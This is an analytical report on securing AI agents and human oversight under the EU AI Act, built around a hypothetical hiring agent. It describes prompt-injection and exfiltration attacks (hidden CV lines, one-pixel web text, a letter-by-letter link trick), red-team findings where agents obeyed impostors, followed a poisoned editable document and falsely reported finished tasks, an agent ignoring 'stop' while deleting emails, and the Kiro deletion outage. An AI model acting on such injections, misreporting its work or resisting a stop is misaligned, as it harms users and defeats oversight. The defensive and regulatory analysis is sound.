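Filters that scan incoming text for injections share a weakness with written instructions. Vendors advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, which Willison regards as a failing grade in security because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. Kim and colleagues report that attackers who adapt to a detector often bypass it. False alarms also matter in hiring. Someone who tests chatbots for a living may well include sample prompts in their CV, and a filter that discards the CV for that reason excludes a qualified applicant.

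### Controls outside the model

Least privilege means giving a system only the access rights its current task needs. This old principle is harder to apply to an agent because the task changes with every request. For the hiring agent, applying it means combining several controls.

The provider can restrict the agent's tool interfaces. Instead of a general email tool, the agent could have one that accepts only an applicant's reference number and a choice of four templates, while ordinary code looks up the address. An injected instruction to send the applicant list to an outside server would fail because the tool has no field for an address or free text.

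Credentials can be short-lived. OpenAI describes a scheme in which each request creates a task token, tied to the person who made the request and the software carrying it out. The system exchanges this token for narrower credentials that work for one resource and one kind of action. Access ends when the recruiter's search ends. The keys should also stay out of the agent's context so that an attacker cannot trick the agent into revealing them.

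The company can check each action separately at the resource it affects. The candidate database would release only the records of people who applied for this post, whatever reason the agent gives for requesting others. Login alone can't enforce this limit, because the agent is properly logged in whether or not its query is legitimate.

The agent should have its own identity. If it uses the recruiter's account, it inherits all the recruiter's permissions, perhaps including access to salary files. If it has its own account, the company can grant it fewer permissions. Nannini and colleagues add that the agent's actions must never exceed the rights of the person asking, because otherwise a junior recruiter could use it to read what only the HR director may see. It is less clear who should be recorded as acting when an agent acts on someone's behalf. Kim and colleagues find that platforms differ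 in whether they attribute actions to the human user, the particular agent or a temporary identity for the task.

Logs should separate what the user did from what the agent did. Otherwise, if an agent rejects 20 applicants overnight, the record may show that the recruiter rejected them. OpenAI recommends recording who started the task, which agent ran it, what it attempted, which checks applied and what changed. These records also help in an emergency, because stopping an agent and withdrawing its access are separate operations. Ending the task may leave a token valid at another service, and cancelling the token does not halt work already under way.

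These controls fail if they leave another path open, and attackers have repeatedly found one. In November 2025 researchers showed that Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked its agent from opening certain files directly but still let it read them through the command line. AutoGPT, an open-source agent that Kim and colleagues examined, checked only the first word of each command line against a list of permitted commands, so a forbidden command could follow a permitted one on the same line.

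In a subtler case from July 2026, Anthropic had restricted the web tool in its Claude chatbot so that injected text could not make it put private data into a web address. Willison reports that Ayush Paul got around this by building a site with one link per letter of the alphabet and a pretext for the chatbot to spell out the user's name by following the links. The name then appeared in the site's visitor log, and the same trick revealed the user's home city and employer. Anthropic has since closed the gap. The restriction held outside the model, but nobody had anticipated that a sequence of permitted clicks could send a message.

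*A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), which covers 274 papers, finds that stronger protection consistently takes more time and computing, and that no single defence does well on every important measure. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can lead staff to use less supervised tools. For example, a recruiter who has to request access for every search may paste the CVs into a private chatbot account.

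### The lethal trifecta and the rule of two

Nobody can guarantee that an agent will ignore injected text, so rules of thumb aim to limit the harm such text can cause. One is based on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent that combines all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the data and send it out. Willison advises removing one of the three, and external communication is usually the easiest to remove.

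OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which began rolling out to ChatGPT users in June 2026, limits outbound network requests. This makes it much harder for an attacker to get data out, although injected text can still affect an answer. Willison welcomes the design, though he infers from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, builds on the trifecta. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

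- [A] It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It changes state or communicates externally.

Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because "changes state" includes deleting a file or booking a meeting, even if no data leaves the company. Meta would not let an agent that needs all three properties run autonomously, and would require a person's approval or another reliable check.

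The hiring agent has all three properties. It reads CVs from strangers, searches a database full of personal information, sends emails and books interviews. A provider that wants to follow the rule has several options, none of them free:

- Without [A], applicants would fill in a form with tick boxes and numbers. This could work for a warehouse job but hardly for a finance director.
- Without [B], the agent would see one application at a time and no database. A hidden line could then leak only what its author already knows, but the agent could not compare applicants.
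- Without [C], the agent would draft the emails and a recruiter would send them.

A better design splits the work between two components. The first opens a single CV, has no tools and fills in fixed fields, such as "forklift licence: yes or no" and "years of warehouse experience". The second uses only these fields, not the CVs, to rank applicants and book interviews. Kim and colleagues class this kind of design as privilege separation and note that it makes agents less useful. Here, the ranking would miss experience that fits none of the fields, such as keeping a depot running through a flood. But the fields also leave no room for instructions to the second component. At most, a hidden line in a CV can make the first component record a false answer, such as a licence the applicant doesn't have, and employers already have ways to deal with false claims about licences.

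For hiring, the main shortcoming of both rules is that they do not protect the ranking itself. An agent that only produces a ranking for the recruiter to read has untrusted inputs and private data but no way to send anything, so it satisfies Willison's rule and, on most readings, Meta's. A hidden line can still move one applicant from fortieth place to first, and whoever was fifth loses an interview. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent what it calls lower-consequence outcomes, such as misinformation in the agent's response. That description is fair for a travel assistant, but in recruitment a false ranking is the harm that made the system high-risk.

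Meta's rule is also harder to apply to an agent with persistent memory. The rule applies within a session, and a new session begins with a fresh context, but such an agent copies old notes into it. If one of those notes came from a poisoned CV, the new session contains untrusted input from the start, even if the agent opens no outside documents. A provider that applies the rule therefore has to treat memory as untrusted unless it controls what the agent may write there.

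Meta also says that the rule does not address excessive privileges or an agent's own mistakes, offers little help if a user confirms every warning without reading it, and does not fit some uses well, such as agents working unattended in the background. The rule works best as a quick way to spot a dangerous design, and a design that passes still needs the other controls.

### What tests of real agents have found

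In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), 20 AI researchers had two weeks to try to break six agents. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine with email, persistent memory, a command line and the chat service Discord. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The agents were deliberately given unrestricted tool use and could rewrite their own operating instructions.

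The researchers documented eleven failures, several of them simple. In one, a person who did not own the agent claimed to be in a hurry and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to that person, and then the full text of nine messages. Another agent refused to reveal the social security number in an email, but when the researcher asked for the email itself, it supplied the full text, including the number.

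In one test of how agents recognise their owners, a researcher changed their Discord display name to the owner's. In the existing channel, the agent checked the permanent user ID and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier attempt. There it accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative control. Checking the user ID outside the model would have stopped this, because the researcher's ID never changed.

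In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent to co-write a "constitution" for its Discord server and keep a link to the document in its memory. The document was on a website where the researcher could edit it. The researcher later added invented holidays with special rules, and the agent followed them, trying to get other agents to shut down and sending emails without permission. The snapshots that Nannini and colleagues propose for detecting drift therefore need to include linked documents as well as the agent's memory. A weekly copy of the memory alone would have contained the same harmless-looking link each time, even as the linked text changed.

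Some attacks failed. An agent decoded disguised instructions and refused to pass them on, rejected orders embedded in an image, and dismissed more than 14 variations of fake administrator commands. The crude technical tricks worked less well than ordinary social pressure, which suggests that a test suite made only of obvious injections would overstate an agent's security.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur. Their study could not have produced a failure rate because its 20 participants were trying to cause trouble. Nannini and colleagues cite the study as direct empirical support for enforcing limits outside the model. The study shows what can happen without such limits, but it did not compare agents with and without them.

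Kim and colleagues surveyed 128 papers and other documents from 2023 to October 2025, of which 51 present attacks and 60 present defences. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) lists the survey as accepted at USENIX Security 2026, a leading academic conference. Kim and colleagues also examined six open-source agents, three for coding and three for browsing the web. All six kept activity logs, but none had software that monitored them for suspicious patterns. None tracked how untrusted text influenced later actions or had proper identity management for the agent.

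Kim and colleagues studied five AutoGPT vulnerabilities and found that every patch dealt with consequences. For example, one made a configuration file read-only but did nothing about the injected text that could lead the agent to overwrite it. They count this as a gap. The argument for controls outside the model supports roughly this approach, provided the patches cover every harmful consequence, which these did not. The five vulnerabilities date from 2023 and 2024, so newer agents may do better.

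According to Nannini and colleagues, tool misuse and privilege escalation (gaining more access than one should have) were the most frequently reported category in OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, released in December 2025. They write that OWASP, too, places the remedy where actions run rather than in the model. Reviewers from the European Commission and NIST, the US standards institute, took part. The list reflects practitioners' consensus on priorities and gives no success rates.

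The most recent measured success rate for injection attacks is encouraging. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack coding agents, in the versions current on 17 July 2026, using 72 injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. According to Anthropic's account, which Willison quotes, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in "auto mode", in which software decides which actions may go ahead. In a separate test, auto mode would have blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. That test did not involve injections, but it shows that auto mode can let dangerous commands through.

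The calculation used earlier for the 3,000 test runs gives an upper limit of about 0.4% for the true success rate, or closer to 4% if success depends mainly on which of the 72 scenarios the attacker uses. If an employer has 50,000 applicants a year and 1% of them try an injection, those limits would allow about 2 or 20 successful manipulations out of 500 attempts. The 1% is an assumption for illustration, and results for a coding agent may not apply to a hiring agent. The 500 attempts might also all use the same wording if applicants copy one that works.

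Willison would like more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package's ordinary-looking set-up instructions tell the agent to download a second, malicious package. The letter-by-letter attack on Anthropic's chatbot, which became public in the same month as the test, concerned a different product, but nobody had put the idea in a list of scenarios.

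The evidence does not settle whether prompt injection is permanent. Shapira and colleagues call it a structural feature of language models, because instructions and data arrive as the same kind of token. The July result weakens that argument in practice, since a model can apparently learn to resist a wide range of attacks without a separate channel for data. But this resistance is not guaranteed, and a provider that wants to limit the worst outcome still needs a guarantee. Restricting the agent's tools can provide one against leaks and unauthorised emails. No such restriction prevents a manipulated ranking, so there the provider depends on the model's own resistance and on designs that keep raw CVs away from the ranking step.

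### Treating the agent as an insider

In September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars through prompt injection. Two months later researchers showed how such a theft could begin with an attack on Antigravity. As Willison describes it, a web page disguised as a guide to business software contained instructions in type one pixel high. The agent collected code and cloud-access keys from the user's files and used its browser to send them to an outside site.

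A perimeter offers little protection once an attacker controls something that already has access. In this case, the attacker did not have to break in because the agent was already working among the user's files. The browser could visit only a list of permitted sites, but the default list included one where anyone can set up a page that records incoming data. Willison advises that any keys coding agents can see should be for non-production accounts with strict spending limits, so that a stolen key does little damage.

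More generally, OpenAI advises companies to think of an agent as an actor inside the organisation and not only as a service. The limits on its access should hold even when it makes mistakes or pursues the wrong goal, and security staff should be able to stop the agent.

This replaces the perimeter model's third premise with a more cautious one. Banks already assume that a trusted employee may be dishonest or deceived, so they limit what each person can do alone and keep records. The comparison fits the hiring agent well in that respect, but less so in others. A company can interview an employee it suspects, and the threat of dismissal deters some misconduct, but neither works on software. A deceived employee also makes one mistake at a time, whereas the same trick may work on every copy of an agent at every employer that uses it.

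### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems is in Article 15(5). Nannini and colleagues cite Article 15(4) for this requirement, but that paragraph deals with robustness. Under paragraph 5, a system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses, and the protective measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The paragraph also names attacks specific to AI, including tampering with training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, and attacks on confidentiality.

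A CV with a hidden line fits this reasonably well. The list does not name prompt injection, but the line is an input designed to produce a wrong output. It is more sensible to treat the applicant as "unauthorised", even though the employer invited the CV, because the applicant had permission to apply but not to alter the ranking. The confused deputy fits too, because the attacker changes how the system is used.

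Memory poisoning falls under the general duty because an agent's notes change the system's outputs, but the listed attack on training data does not cover it because those notes are not training data. The paragraph does not cover an agent's misuse of permitted access if no third party is involved, as when the agent writes to an applicant's current employer without having been hacked. The provider has to address that risk under risk management and robustness instead.

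Nannini and colleagues argue that compliance requires limits enforced at the agent's interfaces. The Act does not name any technique, so this is an inference, though a strong one. Meta describes prompt injection as an unsolved weakness in all language models. A provider that knows this and relies on an instruction in the prompt will find it hard to argue that its measures suit the risk. The Act does not demand perfect resistance, however, so a provider with well-restricted tools need not prove that injection never works.

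Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse of agents, whereas the Code of Practice for general-purpose models calls for extensive security measures. The Code is voluntary and is aimed at model developers. It may make the model inside the hiring agent harder to manipulate, but it does not stop the software company from giving that model an unrestricted email tool.

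### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Nannini and colleagues consider it the EU product law whose scope most naturally covers agents, including those that are not high-risk, because it expressly includes standalone software.

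The law does not cover every agent. Remote processing counts as part of a product if the product needs it to work, but a service that customers reach only through a web browser generally falls outside. The software company could therefore sell the hiring agent as an installed program with a cloud component and come under the law, or sell the same functions as a website and avoid it, even though the security risk to applicants would be much the same.

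Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. Most of the other duties begin on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's high-risk rules for hiring.

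Suppose the software company learns in December 2026 that applicants are successfully using a particular hidden line. If its product falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the company probably has to report this, because the law's broad definition of a vulnerability includes a product's susceptibility to such text. Discovering the manipulation is harder, because a manipulated ranking looks like any other unless someone compares it with the CVs, whereas a stolen database may turn up for sale.

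From December 2027, products must also come without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The law counts a vulnerability as exploitable only if an attacker can use it effectively in practice. Without that limit, the requirement could keep every agent off the market, because language models are known to be open to injection. If a provider restricts an agent's tools so that injected text cannot cause harm, it can argue that the weakness is not exploitable. This argument is much stronger for the email tool than for the ranking.

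Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system covered by both that act and the AI Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and the manufacturer's processes satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements. The manufacturer must also demonstrate, in its declaration of conformity, the level of protection that Article 15 requires. Because of this second condition, a provider that encrypts data and issues updates must still address prompt injection. The presumption of compliance does not extend to accuracy or robustness.

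### What product-security standards leave out

Standards will have to turn these duties into requirements a provider can test. The AI Act's cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is still in development. ISO/IEC 27090, an international document on AI security, addresses prompt injection and privilege escalation through chains of tools. But Nannini and colleagues explain that it is guidance without testable requirements, so a provider can use it to list threats but not to prove compliance. They also find no official comparison between it, prEN 18282 and a third set of requirements from the standards body ETSI, so a company that follows all three has to work out the overlaps itself.

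Better drafting would fix much of that, but the assumption that the manufacturer decides what the product is would be harder to fix. Willison observes that vendors usually close a reported leak quickly, but can do little once customers combine tools themselves. The hiring agent might leave the software company with a restricted email tool and pass every test. If the supermarket chain then connects a messaging app without those restrictions, the agent has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, even though each product may be secure by its own standard. OpenAI recommends that companies test combinations of tools as well as single ones, and review any tool whose abilities change after an update, but this advice is not binding.

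Agents that work together raise a similar problem. Nannini and colleagues cite research by Schroeder de Witt on attacks that arise only when agents interact, such as a manipulation that spreads from one agent to the next, or a series of steps that each look harmless. Testing the extractor or the ranker alone would not reveal these attacks.

Product-security standards also protect systems against attackers, but an agent can harm many people without being attacked. Nannini and colleagues note that the Cyber Resilience Act can require an agent to be secure but cannot require that its normal operation harms nobody. The rest of the AI Act covers part of this gap for high-risk agents. A general office agent that is not high-risk could be perfectly secure and still email an applicant's current employer, and no EU product law would have required anyone to test for that before release.

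## Human oversight: what a person can see, judge and stop

Restricting the hiring agent's tools cannot prevent every harmful action, because the email tool it uses to reject unqualified applicants also lets it reject qualified ones. The AI Act relies partly on a person to control the remaining risks. At the supermarket chain, the recruiter has to notice when the agent is about to reject a qualified applicant and stop it.

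### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is mainly a design requirement for providers. According to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while in use. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". (Nannini and colleagues at one point cite paragraph 4 for this rule.) The provider can build these measures into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

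Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

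Paragraph 5 of Article 14 requires two people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border authorities. The article has no such rule for hiring.

Article 26 requires the supermarket chain, as deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority (paragraph 2). The chain must also monitor the agent according to the provider's instructions and suspend its use if a risk arises (paragraph 5), and keep the logs it controls for at least six months (paragraph 6).

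Deployers must follow the instructions for use, so the software company can write "a recruiter must check every rejection" into them, and a chain that ignores this breaks the law. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the rules leave a gap, because the provider has to specify oversight measures but the deployer has no clear duty to carry them out. That seems too pessimistic, although vague instructions would leave the chain's duty unclear.

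*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls only on providers, although the people prone to it work for the deployer. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it cannot decide how many applications a recruiter has to handle in a morning.

### Approving, supervising and reviewing

People use "human in the loop" for very different jobs. Melanie Fink, a scholar of European law, notes in Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) that it can mean an engineer at the training stage, an official who reviews individual outputs, or someone who can stop the system.

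A recruiter could oversee the hiring agent in three ways. With approval before each action, the agent drafts a rejection email and sends it only after the recruiter agrees. With live supervision, the agent sends emails by itself while the recruiter watches and can interrupt. With review afterwards, the recruiter reads the rejections the day after the agent sends them.

Reviewing emails after they are sent can reveal patterns that no single email would, such as an unusually high share of rejections among applicants over 50, but it comes too late for the people who received them. Nannini and colleagues conclude that later review is not enough for irreversible actions if the remaining risk to health, safety or fundamental rights would be unacceptable. In such cases, a person has to be able to intervene before or during the action.

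### The premises, tested on three actions

An overseer can intervene in time only if they see the relevant step, understand it, have time to consider it, have the authority to object, and can stop or undo the action. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists similar conditions: causal power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. The last condition is easy to forget, but a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly has a reason to approve whatever the agent proposes.

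Suppose the chain lets the hiring agent send rejections, delete duplicate applicant records and pay applicants' travel expenses.

| Premise | Rejection email | Deleting a record | Paying expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the relevant step | Sees the email, but not the ranking behind it | Only if the screen shows both records | Yes, if the receipt is next to the amount |
| Understands it | Only after reading the CV and comparing others | Usually | Usually |
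| Has time | Rarely, with 155 rejections at once | Usually | Usually |
| Has authority | Only if recruiters may overrule the ranking | Perhaps not, if another department owns the database | Up to a spending limit |
| Can stop or undo it | Only before sending | Yes, if there is a backup | Before payment; afterwards the recipient may have to cooperate |

The payment is the easiest action to oversee, even though it looks the most dangerous, because everything the recruiter needs fits on one screen. The rejection email is the hardest. It looks harmless, but a polite, correctly addressed email can still go to someone whose forklift licence the agent overlooked several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) identifies this as a new problem, in addition to the familiar weaknesses of permission screens: the information needed to judge an action may not be in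 the action. The provider could show the CV and the reasons for the ranking beside each email, but the recruiter would then need more than a few seconds for each one.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that people can follow agents in real time, because agents work so fast and pass tasks to other agents so often. This is a serious objection to live supervision. It applies less when a person must approve the agent's actions, since the agent has to wait, but then the number of approvals becomes the problem.

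### How much a reviewer can check

Suppose, for illustration, that the chain's hiring agents together take 2,000 actions a day and a recruiter needs one minute to check each. Checking them all would take about 33 hours a day, which would fully occupy nearly five people working seven hours each.

The chain could instead use software to select the riskiest 5% of actions. The recruiter would then have 100 to review, which would take 1.7 hours. If 20 of the 2,000 actions are wrong and the software selects 90% of those, 18 reach the recruiter. If the recruiter catches 70% of the 18, the chain stops 63% of the wrong actions (0.9 × 0.7), or between 12 and 13. About seven still go ahead each day, including two that the software missed and five that the recruiter approved.

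A better filter would not help much. One that found 99% of the wrong actions would raise the share stopped to 69%, whereas a recruiter who caught 90% of the wrong actions they reviewed would raise it to 81%. If the recruiter checked all 2,000 actions and still caught 70% of the wrong ones, the share stopped would rise by seven percentage points to 70%, for twenty times the work.

The recruiters would also be unlikely to stay at 70% if each had to check 400 actions a day. If their rate fell below 63%, checking everything would stop fewer wrong actions than checking 5%. Turan (2026) simulated this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using 125 actions of a coding agent. In one version, the reviewer was perfect for the first 50 reviews and then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 39%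 of the dangerous ones got through. The best policy sent the reviewer 72% of the actions, and 22% of the dangerous ones got through.

An attacker could exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among routine ones. Another of Turan's simulations tested this with a reviewer who tired after 25 reviews. When the system referred most routine actions to the reviewer, the attack had a 40% chance of success with 50 routine actions. When the system referred only about a quarter of them, the attack failed until the attacker added around 100.

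These percentages do not apply to a recruiter, because they depend on the fatigue curve that Turan assumed and the actions were deliberately difficult. The simulation does show that more review can make a system less safe under fairly ordinary assumptions.

### What people do with approval prompts

The best data come from coding agents, which often ask before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a careful reviewer might approve just as many. But a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts altogether.

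Anthropic also commissioned a more direct test of attention, in which researchers replaced one permission prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Of the 1,053 paid testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With a reviewer this inattentive, the chain in the workload example would stop 12% of its wrong actions instead of 63%.

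Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands. It missed only six of those that the testers refused, so combining the two would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. A recruiter may take more care over a real person's application, but the gap is too large for the artificial setting alone to explain.

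People did better in an experiment with everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a software background who supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved each action separately let through about 40% of those seven, while an automated reviewer let through roughly 46%, a difference that may be due to chance. People may be better at judging whether an agent has exceeded their wishes than at spotting a dangerous technical command.

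Another group in Yan's experiment set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They saw fewer prompts but let about 60% of the excessive actions through. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually agreed when the agent asked. Fatigue is an unlikely explanation, since nobody saw more than 18 prompts. Reducing the number of prompts therefore does not ensure that people refuse excessive actions.

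The content of an approval prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

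As users gain experience, they tend to stop approving each step and supervise the agent instead. The Decoder reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% after roughly 750 sessions. The share of steps that users interrupted also rose, from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic's interpretation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the figures do not measure how often users stepped in at the right moment.

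*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests that employers counter inattention with deliberate friction in the interface, monitoring for low-quality approvals, rotation of staff between tasks, and regular practice at doing the work without AI. The chain could also measure its recruiters' attention by adding two deliberately wrong test actions a day to the 100 they review, with a safeguard that prevents the agent from carrying them out. After 20 working days it would have 40 test results. A measured catch rate of 70% would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a recruiter who reads the cases from one who approves everything.

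### The overseer as a "liability sponge"

If reviewers miss so much, appointing one may do more to settle who takes the blame than to prevent harm. Nannini and colleagues cite Fink's argument that the overseer risks becoming a "liability sponge" who absorbs responsibility for failures no overseer could realistically have prevented. Fink also warns that organisations may weaken other safeguards because a person is overseeing the system. In the chain's case, the software company might spend less on testing the ranking because a recruiter "makes the final decision", even though the recruiter has 155 rejections to approve before a meeting.

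Leiden University's account describes the same problem among civil servants, who may be formally accountable for decisions they have neither the time nor the understanding to influence. Fink still sees a role for people in the process. They are poor at double-checking an algorithm's accuracy, but they can listen to someone affected by a decision, which is a different task and needs a different design.

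One reply is that oversight does not transfer legal responsibility. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls oversight under Article 14 a control, while accountability under data protection law stays with the organisation. On this view, a recruiter's long record of automatic approvals is evidence that the employer designed the oversight badly. The AI Act supports this, because it places its oversight duties on the provider and the deployer. Under Article 14(2), oversight also addresses, in particular, risks that persist despite the other requirements, so a provider cannot substitute a recruiter's oversight for testing.

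These replies are right about the formal position, but even if the chain is liable to a rejected applicant, it may still discipline the recruiter who clicked "approve". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* adds that no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that uses an agent and the person who reviews its actions. Article 26(2) gives the recruiter some protection by requiring that reviewers have competence, training and authority. It does not expressly mention time, but a recruiter with three seconds per case can hardly use any of these.

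### The Kiro outage

Approval matters most when an action is hard to reverse. In December 2025, an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, involved the company's coding agent, Kiro. Engineers let Kiro change a system, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to GeekWire's summary of a *Financial Times* report that relied on four people familiar with the matter. The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that the engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention.

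Amazon disputes that AI was the cause. In a public reply, it blamed "user error", a misconfigured role that gave the wrong access, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it. Gardhouse and Oueslati call it a "regional outage", which overstates the event if Amazon's account is correct, because the region's computing, storage and database services kept running.

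The two explanations are compatible, since excessive access would have made the deletion possible but the agent would still have had to choose it. Amazon's emphasis on access is reasonable, because tighter permissions would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent decided. But the company also introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, so it evidently did not think correct permissions were enough. Before a deletion like this one, a second person needs only a few minutes to ask whether a less drastic solution exists.

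### Why a stop button needs a safe state

Article 14(4)(e) requires the system to stop "in a safe state", so a halt alone is not enough. If someone had pressed a stop button after Kiro deleted the environment but before it built the new one, AWS would have had neither the old environment nor the new one, and letting the agent finish would have been safer.

The hiring agent has no obvious safe state, whereas a lift is safe when it stands still at a floor with its doors open. Suppose the agent has ranked 160 applicants and is sending 155 rejections when the recruiter notices a mistake and stops it after 60. The other 95 rejections are not sent, but 60 people have already read that they did not get an interview, and some may accept another job that afternoon.

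Gardhouse and colleagues argue that returning an agent to a safe state may be impossible once it has taken irreversible actions. They add that an automatic shutdown works only if someone has specified the triggering events in advance, which is difficult for an agent that keeps meeting new situations. Both points are correct, but they mainly concern undoing and automatic triggers. A provider can still define a state in which it is safe to stop. For the hiring agent, the procedure might be:

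1. Complete or cancel the current tool call, so that no record is left half-written.
2. Cancel every email and booking still in the queue.
3. Withdraw the agent's access, including that of any sub-agents.
4. Give the recruiter a list of what the agent has done and what it has left undone.

The provider can also make more actions reversible. It could hold outgoing rejections for two hours, or hide deleted records for 30 days before erasing them. A short delay matters little in recruitment, where applicants often wait weeks for an answer. It would be much less acceptable for an agent that responds to cyberattacks.

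The stop control must work without the model's cooperation. Yan recounts that a safety researcher told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when told to. A typed "stop" is only an instruction, which the model may ignore, so a proper stop control shuts down the program that runs the tools. Training can also produce behaviour that avoids oversight, so some limits on an agent must be outside the model.

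### Reconstructing an action chain

After stopping the agent, the recruiter has to find out what went wrong. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after release and supervise its operation. For most systems, including the hiring agent, the article does not list which events to record.

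To find out why an applicant was rejected, an investigator needs a log of the recruiter's request, the versions of the model and instructions, the documents and memory notes the agent read, every tool call with its inputs and results, and any approval, as well as the agent's final emails. If the extractor missed the forklift licence, the licence will appear in the stored CV but not in the extractor's output. The investigator needs both records to trace the applicant's low ranking to that error.

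Records of approvals need similar detail. Nannini and colleagues want an unbroken record of the proposed action, the risk assessment, the notice to the responsible person, that person's decision and reasons, and the outcome. A log with just the recruiter's name and the word "approved" would show only that someone clicked. If it also recorded what was on the screen and for how long, an authority could see that the recruiter approved 155 rejections in 40 seconds. Such records amount to close surveillance of staff, so the employer should limit who can see them and for what purposes.

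An agent's own report cannot replace these records. In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the system showed otherwise. The hiring agent might report that it asked all 20 applicants with unreadable CVs for a new copy, while the mail server's records show only 12 messages. The provider should therefore have separate software compare the agent's report with the mail server, the calendar and the database. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that more logging doesn't automatically make oversight easier. It recommends showing users the important actions, unexpected behaviour and the resources the agent accessed.

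### Where to draw the automation boundary

The automation boundary is the line between actions an agent may take alone and actions that need a person's approval. Major platforms already offer more than a choice between approving and rejecting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents can either ask for simple confirmation or hand control back to a person, who can change the details before the action runs. For the hiring agent, a sensible boundary might look like this:

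| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Searching applications and drafting emails | Agent alone |
| Booking an interview | Agent alone, since the recruiter can cancel it |
| Deleting a duplicate record | Agent alone if the record stays recoverable, otherwise a person |
| Paying travel expenses | Agent alone up to €50 with a matching receipt, otherwise a person |
| Rejecting applicants | A person approves the selection before any email goes out |
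| Contacting an applicant's current employer | A person, with the applicant's agreement |

Nannini and colleagues want the level of oversight to reflect both the type of action and the particular case, such as a credit score close to the threshold for a loan. The hiring agent could refer applicants to a person if they fall just below the cut-off, have foreign qualifications or sent files it could not read. Employers could adjust which applicants are referred, but the provider should set a minimum, because a busy employer may otherwise switch off all the approvals.

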